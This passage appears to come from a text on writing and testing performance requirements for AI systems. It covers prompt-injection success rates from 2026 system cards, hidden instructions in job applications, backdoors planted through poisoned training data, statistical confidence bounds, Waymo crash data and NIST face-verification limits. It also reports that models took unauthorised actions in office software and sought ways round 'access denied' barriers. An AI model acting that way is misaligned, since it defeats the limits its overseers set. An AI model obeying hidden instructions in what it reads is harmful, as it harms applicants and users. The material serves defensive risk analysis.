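
| Success rate per attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 15 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 4.9% |

A requirement of "at most 1%" could therefore mean that an attacker almost always fails, or that an attacker with 100 attempts usually gets in. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the rate per attempt has to be below

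1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.05%,

or about 1 in 2,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for the number of attempts in some of its tests. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. In tests where an attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help over several turns, OpenAI allows n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no such help in any of them.

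A deployer can also limit the number of attempts. If the ranking program fails in 1% of attempts, an employer that accepts one version of each application instead of five cuts an applicant's chance of making it fail from 4.9% to 1% without changing the model. This works only if the applicant can't apply again under another name.

### Are attempts independent?

The formula can be checked against published test results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong prompt injections, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

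| Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is fairly close at 10 attempts but badly wrong at 100. The gap is even larger for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

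The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt succeeds in 1 situation out of 20 and none succeeds in the other 19, the chance of at least one success is 5% whether the attacker makes one attempt or 100. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success in all 20 situations, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99%. Whenever the success rate differs between situations but stays fixed within each, the average success rate over many attempts is lower than the formula predicts.

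The average result is good news, but a provider deploys its program in one particular situation. If the ranking program resembles the 1 situation in 20, the first applicant who tries will succeed. The partly hidden no-entry signs showed the same problem, since the average was acceptable even though the network nearly always failed in one condition.

Attackers who learn from their failures cause the opposite error. If they always fail at first and succeed on the tenth attempt, a test of first attempts measures a success rate of zero, and the formula predicts zero for any number of attempts.

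A provider should therefore measure the rate for five attempts directly instead of calculating it from the rate for one. It should have each tester make all five attempts, using what they learned from the previous ones, and count how many testers succeed. This takes more work, for the same reason that counting missed signs takes more work than counting missed images.

### Hidden instructions in the system cards of 2026

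Developers now publish success rates for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack that hides instructions in a CV in white letters. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on the models' February and May 2026 cards, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's September card. Safeguards here are protections added around the model, such as filters that look for hidden instructions.

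| Model and task | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | off | 1 | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | on | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | on | 15 | 8.5% |

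Resistance to attack depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but most attacks succeeded in the graphical interface, so a provider can't apply a figure from one kind of work to another. Resistance also depends on the model's settings. The figures for Opus 4.8 are for the model with reasoning turned on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

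For Opus 4.8 the safeguards cut the rate by a factor of about 60. A provider that relies on them has to include them in its requirement and make sure deployers can't switch them off. It also has to test its own configuration, since it may not get the protections that the model's developer builds into the developer's products. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did when customers connected to it directly without them.

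Resistance has improved quickly. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

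The tests of Opus 5 and Astra both came from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts, but they show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant only if the attacks, tasks and safeguards were also the same. A provider choosing between the two models should test both on its own task.

### Who plays the attacker

OpenAI's card also reports a much better result for Astra from OpenAI's internal tests, in which the model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 3.1%, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks.

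One possible reason for the gap is the choice of attacker. The internal tests use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI also used this approach to make Astra more resistant, so Astra had already been trained against a similar attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company wanted an automated attacker because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests and existing methods of finding new weaknesses did not scale.

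In some of its other tests, OpenAI reduced this problem by using attackers that had not been part of the training. Any provider would be sensible to do the same and set the requirement for a different set of attacks from the one the model was trained against.

Gray Swan's set has a different weakness. Its 1,810 attacks come from rounds held up to April 2026, months before Astra came out, so their creators presumably aimed them at earlier models. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. A fixed set is useful for comparing two versions of a program, but a requirement should let testers change their approach based on how the program responds.

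Results that show no successful attacks call for particular caution. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, and knows of no other benchmark that has successfully attacked that model. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in alarming figures, while developers have an interest in reassuring ones. Both kinds of result can still be correct, because a model may resist one set of attacks in a browser and fail against another in a spreadsheet.

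All these figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses another card from the same month, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which also has a section on prompt injection. If a provider built its ranking program on GPT-6 Astra in September and switches to GPT-6.2, its earlier test results don't carry over. If it keeps GPT-6 Astra, attackers will still have had longer to study the model.

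### Poisoned training data

Testers can't find a backdoor by repeating attempts if they don't know the phrase that triggers it. A requirement for poisoning can instead limit how much harmful material reaches the model during training.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that affects how a provider should word this limit. They planted a backdoor in language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

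The limit on how much training data outsiders can tamper with should be a number of documents rather than a share of the data, because a share permits more poisoned documents as the data grow. For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. A limit of 0.001%, which may seem strict to a provider, would therefore allow more than 1,500 such documents.

Suppose the provider judges that an outsider could plant 1,000 documents in the sources it uses. Checks that remove 90% of them would let 100 through, while checks that remove 70% would let through 300, which was enough in the experiment. Testers can measure the removal rate by planting harmless marked documents and counting how many the checks remove, though a real attacker would try to make the documents look ordinary.

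Other backdoors may need more or fewer than 250 documents, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the models were small compared with the leading ones of 2026, so 250 is not a safe threshold. The provider of the ranking program also has a smaller and more exposed source of data. If it retrains the program every year on recent applications, any applicant can put text into the training data. The provider could reduce this risk by limiting how many applications it uses from one person or address.

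### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A provider that can't raise resistance any further can still reduce the harm by limiting the ranking program's permissions.

| What the program may do | What a successful hidden instruction can cause |
|---|---|
| Suggest an order in which a recruiter reads every application | The recruiter reads the attacker's application sooner |
| Choose the 80 applications that a recruiter reads | One better applicant loses the chance of an interview |
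| Also open stored applications and send emails | The attacker receives other people's personal data |

Suppose 2% of attackers succeed and the program can open all 5,000 stored applications, so one success could expose 5,000 people. If the software around the model lets it open only the 10 applications it needs for a comparison, one success exposes at most 10 people. Without that limit, the provider would have to lower the success rate from 2% to 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, to reduce the expected number of people exposed by the same amount. Few providers could achieve that, and testing it would take a very large number of attempts.

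Such limits make the program less useful. If it can't send emails, somebody in the personnel department has to. The provider could let it draft emails for a recruiter to approve, though automation bias makes that a weaker barrier.

Instructing a model not to take an action is a weaker safeguard than making the action impossible. OpenAI measured how often its models took unintended actions in realistic office software, such as making an unauthorised payment, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

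| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal and the newer one only a little. Astra's data-leak rate was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). These tests were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but they measured the models' own mistakes, not their response to an attacker's hidden instructions. The policy probably helps less against an attacker, because a successful hidden instruction could tell the model to ignore the policy.

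Barriers in the software can also fail if there is a way round them. In another of OpenAI's tests, again with no attacker, models met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that protections outside the model would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. For the ranking program, the strongest arrangement is to run the model without access to email or stored files, so that security doesn't depend on a barrier the model might get round.

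### A requirement for the ranking program

With these pieces, the provider can write a requirement for hidden instructions:

The requirement covers an applicant who controls only her own application, knows which program the employer uses and learns only whether she is invited. She could use text that a recruiter can't see to take a better applicant's place on the shortlist. Each tester gets five versions of the application, may change each version in light of the earlier results, and uses attacks that played no part in training the program. At most 2% of testers may succeed within the five versions, with the same safeguards that employers receive. Whatever the text contains, the program must be unable to open other files or send messages. The requirement expires six months after the test, or earlier if the model or the safeguards change, somebody publishes an attack that works, or employers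 detect more than 400 attempts in a year.

Suppose the provider's acceptance criterion is that at most four people a year may lose their chance of an interview because of hidden instructions, and the provider expects 200 applicants a year to try using them. The limit is therefore 4 out of 200, or 2%. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of 0.4% for each version.

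The limit therefore depends on an estimate of how many people will attack. If the number rose to 4,000, as in the earlier example of the popular video, 80 people would lose their chance even if the program met the 2% limit. To stay within the criterion, the provider would have to lower the limit to 0.1%. If it can't reach that, it can restrict what the program is allowed to do, for example by having a recruiter read every application and using the ranking only to decide the reading order. This removes most of the harm, but it leaves customers with little reason to buy the program.

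The count of 400 detected attempts is meant to give the provider a warning before that point. Since employers will miss many attempts, the provider also needs the fixed date. The choice of six months is a judgement, but a long interval would be hard to defend when the underlying models change every few months.

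## Showing that a requirement has been met

A requirement limits the true rate over all the cases in the operational domain, while a test estimates that rate from a sample. For example, the requirement for hidden instructions allows at most 2% of testers to succeed. If the provider hires 50 testers and one succeeds, the measured rate is exactly 2%. But a program that 9% of such testers could defeat would do at least this well about one time in twenty, so the result is weak evidence that the program meets the limit.

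Testers allow for chance in the results by calculating a *confidence bound*. The 95% upper bound is the highest true failure rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 5% of the time. If one of 50 testers makes the system fail, the bound is 9%. To show that a system meets a requirement, the provider needs this bound, not just the measured rate, to be below the limit. The method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of tests, so a provider that runs 20 tests and reports only the best one can easily report a bound that is too low.

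### The rule of three

The simplest case is a test without failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Pai's braking system is allowed to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, so testers need 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 approaches to signs without a miss. If the test plan allows some misses, the test has to be longer.

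| Misses the test allows | Approaches needed to show 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 10 | 84,800 |

A test with 2 misses in 10,000 approaches matches the permitted rate, but the upper bound on the miss rate is 6.3 in 10,000, about three times the limit. The provider must choose a row of the table before the test starts. If it may extend the test after every miss, it gets several chances to pass, and the bound no longer holds.

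All four tests protect passengers equally well, because a network exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any of them. The longer tests also protect the provider, because they are less likely to fail a network that is better than the limit. A network that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half of what the limit allows, has a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss and about a 76% chance of passing the longest test.

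The formula works only if the trials resemble actual use. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find failures from testing to estimate how often they will occur. Engineers trying to find failures are right to collect foggy pictures and half-hidden signs, but the failure rate on those images isn't the rate pilots will experience. The trials must also be independent, so 15,000 approaches to the same ten signs in one sunny week don't count as 15,000 trials.

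### Pai's 26,393 images

Counting images instead of signs looks cheaper, since the network may miss one image in ten. Pai calculates the size of the test from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 can stray from its true value:

Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

If δ is the accepted chance of a larger deviation, solving for n gives

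n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

The highest tolerable miss rate per image was 12.4%, and the target in the test is 10%. Pai takes half the gap between them as the permitted deviation, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001:

n ≥ ln 2,000 ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 ÷ 0.000288,

which rounds up to 26,393. The measured miss rate will then be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one in at least 999 tests out of 1,000.

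Pai calls this number pessimistic, because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of results. The usual normal approximation, which uses the fact that the rate is near 10%, requires only about 6,800 images. Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for rare failures, because showing a rate of 2 in 10,000 would take tens of millions of approaches, even if the network never missed a sign.

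The 26,393 images must also be independent, but the 12 images of one sign are not. If the network always gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong, the provider needs images of 26,393 different signs, more than the 15,000 it would need to count missed signs directly. Pai wants developers to verify the network with realistic, correlated images, but this formula does not give the sample size for such a test.

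### A sample for every group

The ranking program's false negative rates for women and men may differ by at most two percentage points. Suppose both rates are near 10% and the test includes n qualified women and n qualified men. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n).

For a margin of one percentage point, n has to be 1.96² × 0.18 ÷ 0.01², or about 6,900 in each group. These have to be qualified applicants, because nobody else can be a false negative. If 5% of applicants are qualified, as in the earlier examples, the provider needs 138,000 applications from women and as many from men, and two recruiters have to judge each application. Hardly any employer could supply that many, so the provider would have to combine data from many customers.

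The precision the provider needs depends on the gap it measures. If the measured gap is zero, a margin of error of two points is enough, which requires 1,700 people in each group. If the measured gap is one point, the provider needs 6,900 people in each group, and at one and a half points it needs nearly 28,000.

Many audits check whether the test found a "statistically significant" difference. If a program misses 15% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, a test with 200 of each will find no significant difference about two times in three. Under this rule, a provider can improve its chance of passing by collecting less data. The requirement should instead be that the upper confidence bound on the gap is below the limit, so that a smaller sample makes passing harder.

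This is hard to satisfy for small groups. If 10 of the qualified applicants in a test had a career break and the program shortlisted all 10, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group would still be 26%. Adding people from other groups barely helps, because even with unlimited data on them, measuring a gap to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 qualified people from the small group. If that group makes up 1% of applicants, an ordinary sample would need nearly 7 million applications.

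The problem grows when groups overlap. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If testers check each combination separately at the 95% level, a program that treats everybody alike will produce about two false alarms on average. Testers can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they then need about 2.7 times as many people per group to keep the same precision.

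Providers can partly make up for the shortage of applications from small groups by deliberately collecting more of them, which leaves the error rates within each group unchanged. Testing for direct discrimination by changing only an applicant's stated sex requires far fewer applications, because differences between people no longer obscure the result. For the smallest combinations of characteristics, the provider often still won't know whether it has met the requirement. It should report the bound it reached, here 26%, so that whoever accepts the residual risk can see that the test could not establish a tighter one.

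### Levy and Perl's certificate

Sample sizes mean little until someone has set a limit to test against. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that developers would obtain in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the operational domain, including how much an input may vary, for instance because of glare on a camera. They compare the acceptable failure probability to a speed limit, which also implies a number of accidents that society accepts. Second, statistical software calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if this bound doesn't exceed the maximum set by the authority.

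Stage one would be a large change from prEN 18228, under which providers set their own criteria. Levy and Perl say that developers must not set the limit and that no major jurisdiction has set one yet.

Stage two relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. They need the system's outputs and confidence scores but no access to its internals. For a single picture, RoMA works like this:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies, none of them altered by more than the permitted amount.
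2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random alteration is to push a wrong answer's confidence over a threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pictures from one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

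The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate very small probabilities from few samples. If the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06, a threshold of 0.50 is five standard deviations above the average, and the normal curve gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million that a score exceeds it. RoMA might calculate this from 1,000 copies, none of which fooled the network. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies without a failure support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. The remaining factor of 10,000 comes from the assumption that the scores keep following the curve far beyond any score in the sample, which a check on 1,000 scores can't confirm.

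RoMA's reported estimates are accurate for common failures. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, they were within 1% of the true values. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In an experiment with random typing errors in text, the scores didn't follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. RoMA still estimated robustness of 94.44% and 93.94%, where the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of 5 or 6%, but it amounts to 17 in 10,000, more than eight times the miss rate allowed for Pai's braking system.

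When the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl let the developer narrow the domain until they are, and declare the rest of the domain uncertified. That is acceptable as long as the authority approves the new domain. Otherwise a developer could choose a domain because its statistics are convenient.

A more basic weakness is that gRoMA starts from pictures the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses one pedestrian in ten in unaltered pictures, the calculation leaves those pedestrians out. The result bounds only how often a small disturbance turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and a developer still has to measure the miss rate on unaltered pictures separately. Levy and Perl therefore claim too much when they describe the certificate as a bound on the system's true failure rate.

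Their worked example is an emergency brake for cars, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this limit among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. The example contains no measurements, and they acknowledge that a full validation would need a real system. They also note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For one in a billion at 99% confidence, the developer would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures, or some 73,000 years of testing at a million pictures a second. They also compare a limit per hour with a probability per picture, although a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour.

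The scheme handles changing inputs reasonably well. The certificate covers only the stated domain, and the developer has to repeat the test when the system or the domain changes, which is fairly easy because the software needs no access to the model. In use, a monitor should detect conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, and bring the car to a safe stop. But the monitor can also miss such conditions, so it needs its own performance requirement. Levy and Perl accept that the scheme does not protect against slow drift or events unlike anything the model has encountered.

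Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certification scheme, which does not cover fairness either. RoMA alters pictures at random, as dirt and noise do. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which is what an attacker would search for. An authority could therefore use a RoMA certificate as evidence of stability under random disturbance, alongside separate tests for ordinary errors, gaps between groups and attacks.

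### Self-driving cars

The same arithmetic can be applied to road traffic, because governments count deaths, injuries and miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by the death rate per mile gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

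| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of proving it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not establish safety, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

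Ten years later, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has almost covered that distance with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals with these figures. The table below gives the serious-crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, with a one-sided upper bound calculated from each count.

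| | Million miles | Serious crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 271.3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The overall result is strong, since even the upper bound is far below the human rate. For Atlanta, Waymo reports a reduction of 100%, but the upper bound there is above the human rate, so the data don't yet show that its cars are safer in that city. The data are also inconclusive about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would not quite be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo was no worse.

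The human figures involve more judgement than Waymo's. They come from police records for the same kinds of road, excluding motorways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human figure because about 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists and that under-reporting may vary by city.

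*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of these describe scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. At least two of them agreed on each judgement.

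TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. With so few crashes, chance alone means the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%.

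Teoh and colleagues call their judgements necessarily subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. But the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 crashes, more than twice as many as they included, and errors on that scale seem unlikely.

The results by city are less uniform. AutoGuide reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it reports a rate 4% higher than for human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's own data show its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. The two studies count different crashes over different years, but the results also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and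 Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56), while its figure for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix).

Critics also object to the scope of the data. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures Kalra and Paddock cite. Leaving those deaths out would lower the human fatality rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles and raise the failure-free distance needed to show that a car matches it from 275 to roughly 470 million miles. So the data support a positive risk balance for crashes and injuries on the city streets where Waymo drives, but not yet for deaths, other roads or other companies.

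### Monitoring after release

Nobody could have collected these data before release. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise at fixed intervals as evidence comes in. The rule of three suggests a cautious pace for expanding use. If a system has gone through n uses without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, so another n uses should bring no more than about three failures on average. An authority that can tolerate three failures could let a provider double the total number of uses after each stage without a failure. If a single failure could kill hundreds of people, the authority couldn't allow this, and the provider would need other evidence, for example that the design makes such a failure impossible.

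Actual use also reveals hazards that nobody listed. Teoh and colleagues describe a car from the company Cruise that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A test team could have simulated this only if somebody had imagined it. Actual use also shows how people behave around a system. Only monitoring can establish how often recruiters overrule the ranking program after a year of use, which kinds of applicant its customers attract, or how many applicants try hidden text.

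Software updates complicate the evidence, because Waymo's total combines miles driven over several years, during which the software has presumably changed many times. Quartz put the total at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet now covers around 50 million miles every three months. At that pace, a single version would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the monthly count would rise from about 11 to 23, and Waymo would probably notice within a month or two. If it doubled the rate of serious crashes, there would be about four a year instead of two, which could easily be chance. Monitoring therefore has to track frequent, milder events and assume that the rate of rare, severe ones rises and falls with theirs.

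Showing that a requirement has been met takes a count of uses as well as failures. Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo's rate because American companies don't have to report their mileage. They also call their method unsustainable, since researchers can't keep reading every description as fleets grow.

The ranking program's failures are hard to detect, because a wrongful rejection leaves no damage or witnesses and the applicant doesn't know enough to complain. So the provider has to have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed failures by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The useful program in the earlier example rejected 920 people, 10 of whom were qualified, so recruiters would have to read about 8,800 rejected applications to find 96 failures. To compare women with men, they would need to read about 8,800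 from each group.

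## Conflicting requirements and the overall residual risk

A system can meet all its performance requirements and still be too dangerous to use. Small risks add up, sometimes for the same people, and a measure against one risk can increase another. Article 9(5) of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to judge the overall residual risk as well as the residual risk of each hazard.

Article 9(4), in the text published by the European Commission, requires providers to consider the "effects and possible interaction" of applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems together, and to achieve "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures that fulfil those requirements. A provider probably can't miss one requirement because it exceeded another, since the balance concerns the measures and the provider still has to fulfil every requirement. Neither paragraph contains a method for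 adding up risks.

Face verification is a useful example because all three kinds of requirement apply to it. The software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document and decides whether they show the same person. It makes ordinary mistakes, it makes more of them for some groups than for others, and criminals have good reason to attack it. NIST has published numerical limits for all three problems for identity checks by US federal agencies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a European provider would not have to apply Article 9 to face verification. But the same conflicts between requirements arise in systems that the article does cover.

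### The NIST limits

The software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing two different people that the software accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set different limits for opening an account and for logging in to it later.

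| | Opening an account | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | at most 1% | below 5% (recommended) |
| Difference between groups | no group more than 25% worse than the whole population | no separate limit |
| Attacks with photos, masks and the like that the system accepts | below 7% | below 7% (recommended) |
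| Forged documents accepted | at most 10% | not applicable |
| Genuine documents rejected | at most 10% | not applicable |

If the false non-match rate for the whole population is 0.6%, for example, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. The provider must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and use the same threshold for everybody. NIST calls separate thresholds for each group "not feasible".

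The limits for documents are much looser than those for faces. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the document limits follow a recommendation that the US Department of Homeland Security made after testing products. The 10% limit therefore probably reflects what the products could achieve rather than how much harm anyone considered acceptable.

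### Acceptable parts and an unacceptable total

Suppose a system exactly meets the limits for opening an account. A genuine applicant has to pass both the document check and the face comparison. If the two fail independently, the share of genuine applicants who fail at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%.

The system also has to check that a live person is in front of the camera, and this check will reject some genuine applicants too. NIST's requirements for biometrics allow the system to accept at most 7% of attacks, but they set no limit on how many genuine faces attack detection may reject. A detector that turned away one genuine applicant in five could therefore meet the 7% limit.

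The rejections may also fall on the same people. The 25% rule covers face verification but not document checks. If 5% of applicants have an old type of driving licence, a document check could reject all of them and 5% of everyone else, for a total of 9.75%. This is within the limit, though NIST also requires tests to cover every type of document the service accepts, which should reveal the problem.

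The harm depends on whether rejected applicants can get an account another way, and how quickly. NIST requires a complaints procedure and recommends *trusted referees*, trained people who help applicants who lack the usual documents, for instance because they are homeless or disabled. Rejecting 10.9% of genuine applicants may be tolerable if nearly all of them get their accounts within a day, but if the service has no other way in, they are shut out even though the system passed all its tests.

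For an attacker, the separate checks don't add up in the same way, because the attacker can choose the weakest one.

| What the attacker does | Highest success rate the limits allow |
|---|---|
| Uses a random stranger's document and his own face | 0.01% |
| Uses a stolen document and a mask or photo of its owner | just under 7% |
| Forges a document with his own photo on it | 10% |
| Feeds a generated video into the system in place of the camera picture | no limit |

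The face comparison doesn't help against the forged document, because the selfie and the photo show the same person. Other safeguards, such as comparing the details with official records or sending a code to the applicant's known address, may stop the attacker. For generated video, NIST requires providers to look for signs of forgery and of false cameras, and to document how often their detectors miss forgeries in testing, but it sets no maximum for this miss rate.

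Suppose the provider now raises the match threshold and cuts the false match rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. More genuine users then fail the face match, but an attacker who chooses the easiest route is hardly affected, because forging a document still works up to 10% of the time. A related limitation is that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, which is one reason NIST allows face recognition at login only together with a physical item such as the user's phone.

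### Who bears the risk when the threshold moves

In June 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST presented measurements showing how much false match rates can differ between groups of people at the same threshold (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). In one example, a single algorithm ran at a threshold meant to produce a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The figures below are for pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. The last column shows what would happen if the provider raised the threshold until the group with the highest rate reached NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, assuming that all four groups' rates fall by the same factor.

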